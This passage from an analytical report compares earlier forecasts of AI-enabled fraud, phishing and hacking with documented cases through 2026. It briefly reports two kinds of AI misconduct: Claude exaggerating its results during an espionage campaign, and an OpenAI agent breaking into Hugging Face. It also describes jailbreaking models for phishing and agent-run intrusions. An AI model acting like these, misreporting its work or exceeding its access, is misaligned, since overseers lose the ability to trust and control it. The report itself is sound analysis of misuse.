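Bateman gave no probabilities, but his comments amount to a rough ranking. Deepfakes had already been used in payment fraud. Cloned voices would help scammers who research a family carefully but would be "neither feasible nor profitable" for those who ring thousands of pensioners at random. Fake pornography would make extortion more effective per victim, yet he thought a major shift towards it unlikely because ordinary blackmail paid well and needed little skill. He was more doubtful about threats to whole markets. Anyone trying to start a bank run could post an old photograph of a queue at another bank instead of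 making a deepfake, and a fake good enough to crash a market would take rare political as well as technical skill. He concluded that deepfakes would hurt people and companies but not seriously threaten the stability of healthy economies.

### Payment fraud against companies

In 2019 an employee of a British energy company took a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. He recognised the slight accent and the "melody" of the voice, and sent $243,000 as instructed. The evidence that software imitated the voice comes from the victim's insurer, and Bateman wrote only that the criminals "apparently" used it. Brundage and colleagues had given voice imitation as an example of a new threat about a year earlier, and this forecast soon came true.

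A larger case followed in early 2020, when a manager in Hong Kong approved transfers of about $35 million after a call from someone who sounded like a company director. The case became public in 2021 through a court filing by investigators from the United Arab Emirates. These two cases put payment fraud at stage 2 in February 2023.

The best-known case came in January 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, which police believe the criminals had prepared from public footage. He made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. AI was probably decisive, because the email alone had not convinced him.

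Later that year, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate the head of the advertising group WPP, and others tried the same with the chief executive of Ferrari. Both attempts failed. At Ferrari, the manager who took the call asked about a book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Nothing links these attackers to one another or to the Arup fraud, so payment fraud reached stage 3 in 2024.

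Deepfakes remain a small part of payment fraud by impersonation, usually called business email compromise. Victims reported losses of $3.05 billion to the FBI in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $30 million of that, or 1%, and the Arup loss was nearly as large. The 135 complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $224,000 each in losses, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of this type. That fits Bateman's expectation that criminals would save deepfakes for tailored schemes with big payoffs, though a few large cases could produce the same average.

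### Cloned relatives, false officials and blackmail

In 2020 some scam victims believed that criminals had cloned a relative's voice, but Bateman found no verified case. The evidence is still thin, because a frightened parent on the phone can't tell a clone from an actor. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, compared with $929 million to all romance and confidence scams.

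Impersonations of public figures are better documented. In February 2025 callers using what seemed to be the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a billionaire and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. Bateman had thought that a call from a senior politician would strike some victims as strange, but it evidently seemed less strange to Moratti. In May and December 2025 the FBI warned of people impersonating senior American officials, partly with AI-generated voice messages.

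Identity theft took a form he did not foresee. He imagined a fake call from a supervisor asking an employee for a password. Some criminals instead apply for jobs and disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to get into the company's private network. The FBI put losses from employment scams involving AI at almost $13 million. Hong Kong police reported in early 2024 that criminals with stolen identity cards had used deepfakes to fool face-recognition checks at least 20 times.

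His caution about extortion has held up well. About 2% of extortion complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $2.9 million of the $122 million in losses. Total losses have not boomed either; they were $107 million in 2019. But dollar losses are a poor measure of this crime. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, the threat to publish sexual images, and over 11,000 came from people under 20, many of whom have no money to lose.

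### The Pentagon picture

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building that looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, the main index of American shares, fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, once local firefighters had said there was no explosion.

The 2023 picture is the closest match to the market crash scenario. In 2013, Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence, with no picture, saying that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Bateman recalled that the stock index lost $136 billion in three minutes and regained it in the next three. It seems that a trusted account moves markets more than a convincing image does, so AI at most made the 2023 hoax easier to produce. Nobody has shown that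 the person who made the picture wanted to move the market.

### How much of the money AI accounts for

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in the FBI's AI-related complaints, and very little of the total resembles the Arup case. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and who advertise with fake videos of celebrities and company bosses. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia already force trafficked people to run such schemes, so AI mostly cuts the groups' costs by replacing workers.

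AI is more likely to be decisive in payment fraud, distress scams and the impersonation of officials. Reported AI-related losses from these crimes come to about $42 million, less than 5% of the AI-related total, and even that includes cases in which a chatbot only wrote the emails. Undetected AI use could make the true figure higher, but ordinary fraud was growing anyway. Reported losses to business email compromise rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $3.05 billion in 2025, and cases known to involve AI account for only about 2% of the increase.

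Bateman's list has no scenario for AI-assisted investment fraud, the category with by far the largest reported losses. In his nearest scenario, criminals fake a celebrity's endorsement to push up a share price, not to lure savers onto a sham trading site. He wrongly expected mass-market scammers to stay with older methods. By May 2022 someone was already using a deepfake of Elon Musk to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform. His broader forecast about financial stability was right, since reported losses of $893 million are about 0.003% of American output.

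### Stages and lags

Sexual deepfakes had almost no lag between demonstration and abuse. Researchers showed convincing face manipulation in 2016 and 2017, the first abusive videos appeared in late 2017, and the practice was routine by 2019. Official bodies did not count victims in a way that supports stage 4 until about 2024, so the delay in reaching that stage may reflect late counting more than a late rise in harm. Voice fraud developed more slowly. Lyrebird published its voice imitations in 2017, the first documented fraud came in 2019, and the practice became routine in 2024.

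All four of Bateman's private-contact scenarios have reached at least stage 2, compared with only two of the six public ones, and the evidence for those two is weak. These results support his 2020 complaint that policymakers were neglecting the private scenarios.

| Use | February 2023 | December 2026 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | At least 3 | 4 | Decisive |
| Payment fraud | 2 | 3 | Cost-saving; probably decisive at Arup |
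| Impostor scams (relatives, officials) | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
| Identity theft | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
| Extortion with fake sexual images | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
| Share manipulation with fake remarks or endorsements | 0 | 2, on weak evidence | Cost-saving |
| Share manipulation with AI-run accounts | At least 1 | At least 1 | None known |
| Bank run | 0 | 0, no known case | None known |
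| Market crash | 0 | 0 strict, 2 lenient | Cost-saving at most |
| Fabricated action by a central bank or regulator | 0 | 0, no known case | None known |
| Fake public comments to regulators | 1 | At least 1 | None known |
| AI-assisted investment fraud (not on his list) | 2 | At least 3 | Cost-saving |

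## Checking the forecasts of automated phishing

Phishing was the 2018 report's main example of an old crime that AI would make worse. The forecast rested on an economic argument about which attacks are worth a criminal's time. This argument implies that criminals should start sending many more tailored messages, to people they previously ignored, so the forecast is easier to test than most.

### The economic argument

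Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease the trade-off between one generic email for millions of people and a tailored email for a few, because software would do the labour that makes tailoring expensive. A simple formula captures the choice:

profit = messages × success rate × gain − cost

The success rate is the share of messages that end with a victim losing money, and the gain is what the criminal takes from each victim. Suppose a criminal has $1,000 to spend, pays helpers $10 an hour and takes $500 from each victim. These numbers are invented.

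| Method | Messages for $1,000 | Success rate | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generic text | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $4,000 |
| Tailored by hand, half an hour each | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | −$500 |
| Tailored by software, 5 cents each | 20,000 | 0.25% | 50 | $24,000 |

The handmade messages succeed 500 times as often as the generic message but still lose money. Messages written by software make a large profit, even though they are only half as convincing as the handmade ones.

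The example also shows who should become a target. A handmade message costs $5 and works once in 200 tries, so it is profitable only if each success brings in more than $1,000. For the software, that threshold is $20. A company that might wire $100,000 was worth half an hour of research long before AI. If the argument is right, the biggest change should be for ordinary people with a few hundred dollars to lose, and the smallest for large corporate frauds.

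One weakness is that the formula makes writing look like the main expense. Criminals also have to get past spam filters and move stolen money without being caught, and cheaper writing helps little with either.

### The tweets behind the forecast

Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, describe the ZeroFox tool they first showed in 2016. The tool picked out Twitter users who seemed likely to respond, wrote each of them a tweet on a subject they had posted about, and sent it at an hour when they were usually active. The links led to Google's home page.

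The two researchers sent 90 of these tweets to users of one hashtag and waited two days. They estimated that the click rate was between 30% and 66%. They gave a range because programs also visit links to check whether they are safe. The lower figure covers visits that clearly came from people using Twitter, and the upper one adds visits that probably did.

Seymour and Tully compared this with the 5 to 14% that others had reported for large email campaigns, but tweets and emails are hard to compare. As they pointed out, people on Twitter readily accept broken English. They had no control group that received generic tweets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the personal text from that of choosing receptive users and good timing. The click rate fell sharply without good timing, so timing clearly mattered.

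A two-hour test also compared the tool with one person, who used ready-made messages. The tool reached 819 users and got at most 275 clicks (34%), while the person reached 129 users and got at most 49 (38%). The tool was therefore no more persuasive. It got more clicks because it reached about six times as many people, and the economic argument depends on that greater reach.

Other researchers soon borrowed the method. *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (2018) describes an experiment on whether partisan users would click on links from a fake news outlet before the US midterms. No criminal is known to have used the method in those years. Expectations of AI also stayed modest for some time. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), when Lohn and Jackson modelled phishing in 2022, AI matched human experts only under optimistic assumptions.

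### Tests with language models

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 people at a university an email offering a Starbucks gift card. GPT-4's version drew more clicks than an ordinary phishing email but far fewer than one that people had written using an expert's rules. Everyone in a group got the same text, so the study tested AI's writing, not personalisation.

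A year later the same team also automated the research on each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the AI tool searched the web for each participant, wrote a profile and then wrote an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The AI emails got a click rate of 54%, the same as the experts' email, while a control email got 12%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same rates.

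This result, the usual evidence that AI has caught up with human experts, is weaker than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 73%. The participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails. The AI's individually tailored emails did no better than the single email the experts wrote for their whole group, an invitation to apply for research posts that was well chosen for students and researchers.

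AI did much worse in the largest test so far. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. About 10% of the people who received these messages clicked. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got 24% to click. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them.

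In the study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2 among people who had information about them online. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost triples the rate, but most of their generic emails went to people without such information, who could not get a personalised one. A few hundred people with information online also got generic emails, and they clicked more often than those without, at about 7% for the AI's text and 5% for the human one.

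Having more information about its targets didn't make the AI's phishing emails more effective. People with the least material online clicked on 12.7% of the personalised emails, while those with the most clicked on 6.3%. With more material to work from, the software paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, saw a similar effect when they asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. The odds that someone would say they'd click rose 28% with each extra level, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the study measures what people think they would do.

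Other tests add detail about who is exposed:

- *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) covers about 9,000 university employees who received phishing emails written as if from inside their own organisation. Czybik and colleagues summarise the result as AI matching human writers.
- In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), ten Instagram posts per person were enough for AI to write emails that referred to the person's life. The researchers analysed about 18,000 such emails but did not measure whether the targets would have clicked.
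- Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked. They call these people "compromised", although all they had done was open a link. With no comparison group, the test can't show whether AI made any difference.

| Test | People | Generic email | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
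| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44%; 43–81% with the expert's rules |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54%; 56% with a human check |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | Not tested | Not tested | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | About 4% | 24% | 10% |

These click rates can't be compared across rows, because the participants and the warnings they had received differed. Czybik and colleagues also used small models that run on private computers, so a better model would probably have narrowed the gap with the human writer.

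All the tests indicate that tailoring emails with AI is extremely cheap. Czybik and colleagues paid about 3 cents per email, and Heiding's team paid about 4 cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand took Heiding's team 34 minutes per person.

### Is it really fifty times as profitable?

Heiding and colleagues used their 2024 results to estimate profits and concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They assumed a gain of $136 per successful attack and, lacking better data, used figures from legitimate online marketing to estimate the share of clicks that earn money. In the middle case, that share is 2.35%. A phisher who could otherwise earn the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour would then make about $95 an hour more than that wage with AI, but would lose money by writing expert emails by hand.

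That comparison is unfair to the human writers. In the model, each expert email takes half an hour of work, though the experts in the experiment wrote one text for a whole group. Each generic email takes 15 minutes, so generic phishing always loses money in the model. But criminals have made a living from it for decades by sending one text to a great many people.

The estimate also depends heavily on the click rate. Using the German university's 10% instead of 54% lowers the estimate from $95 to about $11 an hour. That would still attract someone on a low wage, but the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. The 2018 argument still holds in direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

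### What criminals did with AI

The spam study by Barracuda and two universities covered hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the company had caught. Emails sent before ChatGPT launched were almost certainly written by people, so the researchers used them to measure how often their detection software mistook human writing for AI writing. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. The economic argument predicts this difference, because saving half an hour of writing has little effect on whether a $100,000 fraud is worthwhile.

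Criminals' actual use of AI fits the forecast less well. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly correcting typos and grammar "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that they seem to test different wordings to see which gets past defences and wins more clicks. This supports the prediction that attackers would no longer need to write the victim's language well, but not the prediction of mass tailoring, because polishing a message does not tailor it to each recipient.

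The evidence of tailoring comes from AI developers. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of several state-backed hacking groups. Three of them, from China, Iran and North Korea, had used OpenAI's models to write text probably meant for phishing. In January 2025 Google reported that another Iranian group, APT42, had used its Gemini models to research individual defence experts and write phishing material. Heiding and Lermen note that by late 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks, but many of these had nothing to do with phishing.

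Criminals also use chatbots for longer conversations. Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen documented forced workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds who had to use language models on their targets.

### Did phishing do more harm?

The FBI's complaint figures show no sign of a boom caused by AI. The first two columns of figures below combine phishing with spoofing (faking a sender's address or phone number), which the FBI counted separately until 2022.

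| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Reported losses | Business email compromise complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140,000 | $358 million | 23,775 | $1.78 billion |
| 2021 | 342,000 | $126 million | 19,954 | $2.40 billion |
| 2023 | 299,000 | $19 million | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 193,000 | $70 million | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 192,000 | $215 million | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

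Phishing complaints rose between 2019 and 2023, which Heiding and colleagues cite as a sign of a growing threat, but the complaints peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that reports of internet fraud jumped during the pandemic. Phishing complaints fell by 44% between 2021 and 2025, while AI came to write at least half of all spam.

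Losses are harder to interpret. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports losses of $215 million, eleven times the 2023 total. A series starting in 2023 would therefore show a sharp rise coinciding with the spread of AI. But the 2019 total was also higher than the 2023 total, and such swings probably owe more to a few large thefts, or to how complaints are classified, than to any technology.

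The number of business email compromise complaints was almost the same in 2025 as in 2019, but the average loss rose from about $75,000 to $123,000, and inflation explains less than half of the increase. More convincing emails could have contributed. But total losses rose mostly before 2023, when criminals still had little access to good AI-generated text.

Complaints remain a poor guide to how often criminals use AI. Only about 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise in 2025 mentioned AI, while 14% of the messages in the Barracuda data were classified as AI-generated.

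The most likely explanation for this is that AI mostly replaced labour in attacks that would have happened anyway. Nobody can prove it, because we don't know how much phishing there would have been without AI. Francia and colleagues cite an industry count of just over a million phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025, a historically high level. They also warn that published reports measure such different things that we can't tell from them whether phishing has become more targeted. If attacks stayed high while complaints fell, defences may have blocked more attacks, or people may have reported fewer of them.

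### How much defences absorbed

Brundage and colleagues thought spam filters might hold up well, because a large provider can learn from all its users' mail at once. But in the German experiment, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The emails contained no malicious software, though, and they reused a few sender names, which a filter could have learned to block once somebody reported them. A real campaign of thousands of messages would face the same risk of being blocked.

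AI can also help to catch phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is far too few to show that it rarely flags legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flagged one in ten, which is too many for a usable email filter, would still have about a 15% chance of making no mistakes on 18.

Protection after someone clicks probably matters more. A stolen password is much less useful if the account also requires a code or a physical key, and companies can limit what any one account can reach. Czybik and colleagues recommend both measures because some people will always click. Banks can also block payments to scammers. One volunteer who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

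Click rates don't account for these defences, so a fivefold rise in clicks need not mean a fivefold rise in losses. How much each defence contributed to the fall in complaints is still a guess, because no published study measures how many AI-written attacks each one stopped.

### How far the scenario has come

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, three months before the 2018 report's five-year horizon ended. Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that AI-written spam began to rise that month and kept rising until early 2024. Some criminals were therefore probably using AI by the end of February 2023. But a slight rise in spam flagged by AI-detection software doesn't identify a malicious case, so this evidence puts the scenario at stage 1 or higher on that date.

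As of December 2026, the grade depends on how much of the scenario has to come true. On a lenient reading, criminals only have to use AI to write phishing messages. The three state-backed groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named in February 2024 meet the test for stage 3. On a strict reading, software has to research each victim as well as write the message. APT42 used Gemini for both, which is enough for stage 2, but according to Google, people directed the work. Nobody has documented criminals running a fully automated system like the one Heiding's team built.

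| Part of the scenario | February 2023 | December 2026 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes phishing messages (lenient reading) | At least 1 | 3 | Cost-saving |
| AI researches each victim and tailors the message (strict reading) | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
| Chatbots win a victim's trust in long conversations | No case found | At least 2 | Cost-saving |

The last and most tentative part of the scenario, a machine posing as someone on a video call, came true in the Arup fraud of January 2024.

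Stage 4 is out of reach on present evidence, because the 51% figure counts messages and not victims.

Routine use was documented in February 2024, about seven and a half years after Seymour and Tully's demonstration in the summer of 2016 and six years after the 2018 report was published. It may have begun a year or so earlier, since developers had only just started to publish such cases. Most of the delay came from the need for better technology. Criminals ignored the tweet-writing tool for years, then took up general-purpose chatbots within about 15 months of ChatGPT's launch. Brundage and colleagues were right that the technology would be ready within five years, but only just, and widespread use arrived about a year after that period ended.

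## Checking the forecasts of AI-enabled hacking

Criminals can get into a computer system by fooling a person, as in phishing, or through a mistake in the software. Finding such mistakes and writing code that uses them (an exploit) requires rarer skills than writing a convincing email. The 2018 report predicted that AI would supply those skills. Seven of its 19 scenarios concern hacking or attacks on AI systems, and most of the evidence about them is less than two years old.

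### What forecasters expected

Brundage and colleagues started from a labour shortage. They cited a survey in which 82% of decision-makers at organisations in eight countries reported a lack of cybersecurity skills, and noted that attackers also struggle to recruit skilled people. They predicted that software trained on past flaws would find new ones faster and write the exploits, and that hacking tools would choose targets, avoid detection and adapt when a victim responded. They expected such tools to outperform people eventually, "though perhaps not for some time".

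Brundage and colleagues relied on evidence from research because they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. Their main example was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between hacking programs. Ko's *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) describes how the finalists' systems found, proved and repaired flaws in real time. Although the winner did poorly against people, Brundage and colleagues agreed with the organisers that such systems would improve quickly. They expected much of the progress to come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Most people in the 2017 Black Hat poll expected real attacks within a year, and Brundage and colleagues also thought they were likely soon.

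Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues were more cautious in *Automating Cyber Attacks* (2020), a paper for CSET. They divided an attack into six steps: studying a target, preparing an exploit, delivering it, opening a channel for sending commands, moving to other machines in the network, and stealing or destroying something. They expected machine learning to help with finding flaws, fooling people and hiding from defenders, but argued that most attackers had no obvious need for it because ordinary automation already worked. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage without machine learning.

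Buchanan and colleagues also pointed out that a machine learning system needs data about a network to move through it unnoticed, and an attacker who has that data has usually broken in already. They thought powerful states would probably benefit most, because few people understood both hacking and machine learning. They acknowledged that all this could change if the techniques became easier to use, and thought it unwise to rule out a usable reinforcement-learning system for attackers within a few years.

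The 2018 and 2020 forecasts mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do. They differed, as the forecasts of political deepfakes did, about whether attackers would bother to use it.

### Little documented use before 2023

By the end of February 2023, nobody had publicly documented a criminal or a state using AI to find a software flaw or run an intrusion. The closest case in the CSET paper is Emotet, a large network of hijacked computers, which some analysts speculated used machine learning to recognise the decoy machines researchers set up to study it.

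*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker built by the newsletter writer Daniel Miessler, lists attacks in which hackers used AI or probably did. It begins in January 2023 and has only five cases for that year, all of which relied on a faked voice or face. The absence of earlier cases is weak evidence that none happened, as it is for AI-written phishing.

The first good evidence came from the five state-backed groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in February 2024. Apart from drafting phishing texts, the hackers had mostly asked for help with ordinary office tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Miessler's tracker has 27 cases for 2024, and in every one AI only assisted a person. Through 2024, the record fits the cautious 2020 forecast much better than the 2018 one.

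### AI starts to run the intrusions

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included health-care providers and emergency services. Claude worked on most stages of the intrusions, helped decide which files to take, and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

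Three months later Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In its memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the think tank IAPS described this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It added that the operation's impact was unknown.

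Several security researchers doubted the account. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers, and some wondered how hackers could get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users did. Anthropic itself said Claude had exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which may require the most judgement. The percentage is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that the hackers used AI is strong because it comes from the model's developer.

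Some malicious programs now query a language model while they run. Ukraine's government computer-emergency team reported one in July 2025 and linked it to Russian military intelligence. In November, Google wrote that this was the first such program it had seen in live operations. Outside researchers found this and similar programs crude and easy to detect. The technique has since spread to phones, in a program called PROMPTSPY. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that Google found no Play store apps containing it.

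### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. The company said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

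A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many people in the industry thought the alarm was exaggerated. Early users quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) said people still had to direct such models and check their results. But few attackers could have had the model by then, so a quiet month shows little about what it would let them do.

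In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, which the announcement had not distinguished. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

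The model's improvement at finding flaws is harder to measure because no good test existed. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and more searching finds more flaws even if the tool is no better. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose developers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at the task, but curl may also have had few flaws left to find.

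The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated multi-step attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these tests. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

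Restricting access to one model helps only until others catch up. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no company can cut off a malicious user's access to it.

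### The second half of 2026

Reported cases then rose quickly. Miessler's tracker lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. These totals also include deepfake frauds, and only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

The share of cases in which AI did at least part of the attack work itself is more informative than the total number of cases, because more publicity alone would raise the total without changing the share. That share rose from 16% in 2025 (13 of 80 cases) to 45% in 2026 (79 of 177). Companies may prefer to publicise the cases in which AI did the most, but that would probably not account for an increase this large.

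Some of the new evidence comes from governments, which do not sell security software:

- The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports on the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure.
- India's national computer-emergency team warned in November that AI-assisted attacks were causing unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

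Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider in which the intruders reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. It linked the attack to a hacking tool called CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The security company TrendAI had already connected the same tool to attacks on targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, October 2026). One Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly broke into more than 100 company websites for about $50, or about 50 cents each (IBTimes UK, *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, 2026).

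In April, a Google executive said that fully AI-run attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In November, Google announced what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system watched for new patches to common software and attacked machines that had not yet installed them. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

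The word "first" is open to some doubt, because Miessler's tracker already lists 25 attacks as having run on their own. Investigators differ on when a person is directing an attack rather than just starting it. An OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, but that was a case of an AI system misbehaving rather than of misuse.

The November case is also relevant to the prediction that AI would make attacks harder to trace. The system worked fast but left plenty of evidence, and comments in its code showed that its makers spoke Russian. Google still could not name a group or a state. Hackers have been carrying out attacks like this, easy to notice but hard to attribute, for decades without AI.

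The cautious 2020 forecast had failed by this point, though it did predict that attackers would turn to machine learning if it became easier to use. That was part of the reason it failed. General-purpose language models made machine learning much easier to use, because a hacker could describe a task in ordinary words without collecting data or training anything. Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) counts 154 free AI hacking frameworks. States have benefited, as the Chinese campaign shows, but so have individuals with little money.

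Buchanan and colleagues correctly expected reinforcement learning to matter, since AI companies use it to make their models better at programming. But the researchers pictured attackers training their own systems on simulated networks. Instead, AI companies trained the models, and hackers paid for a subscription or downloaded one.

### Attack against defence

Brundage and colleagues called AI "one of our best hopes" for defending against automated hacking. The results of DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, support the technical side of that hope. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found a flaw in the database program SQLite that nobody had planted.

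The final came a year later. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Tasks in the final cost about $152 on average, and the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit repairs. The totals combine the work of all seven finalists, so a single system would probably have missed more. The teams supplied 11 repairs for the unplanted flaws. Afterwards DARPA had the finalists publish their systems, which helps defenders who cannot afford their own, though attackers can study them too.

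CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. It warned that this could change, for instance if automation let attackers work at machine speed. Attackers also need only one way into systems that defenders must protect in full.

A fix protects people only once they install it, and the defenders' advantage is much smaller at this stage. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so every flaw that defensive AI finds puts people who install the fix late at risk for a while. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

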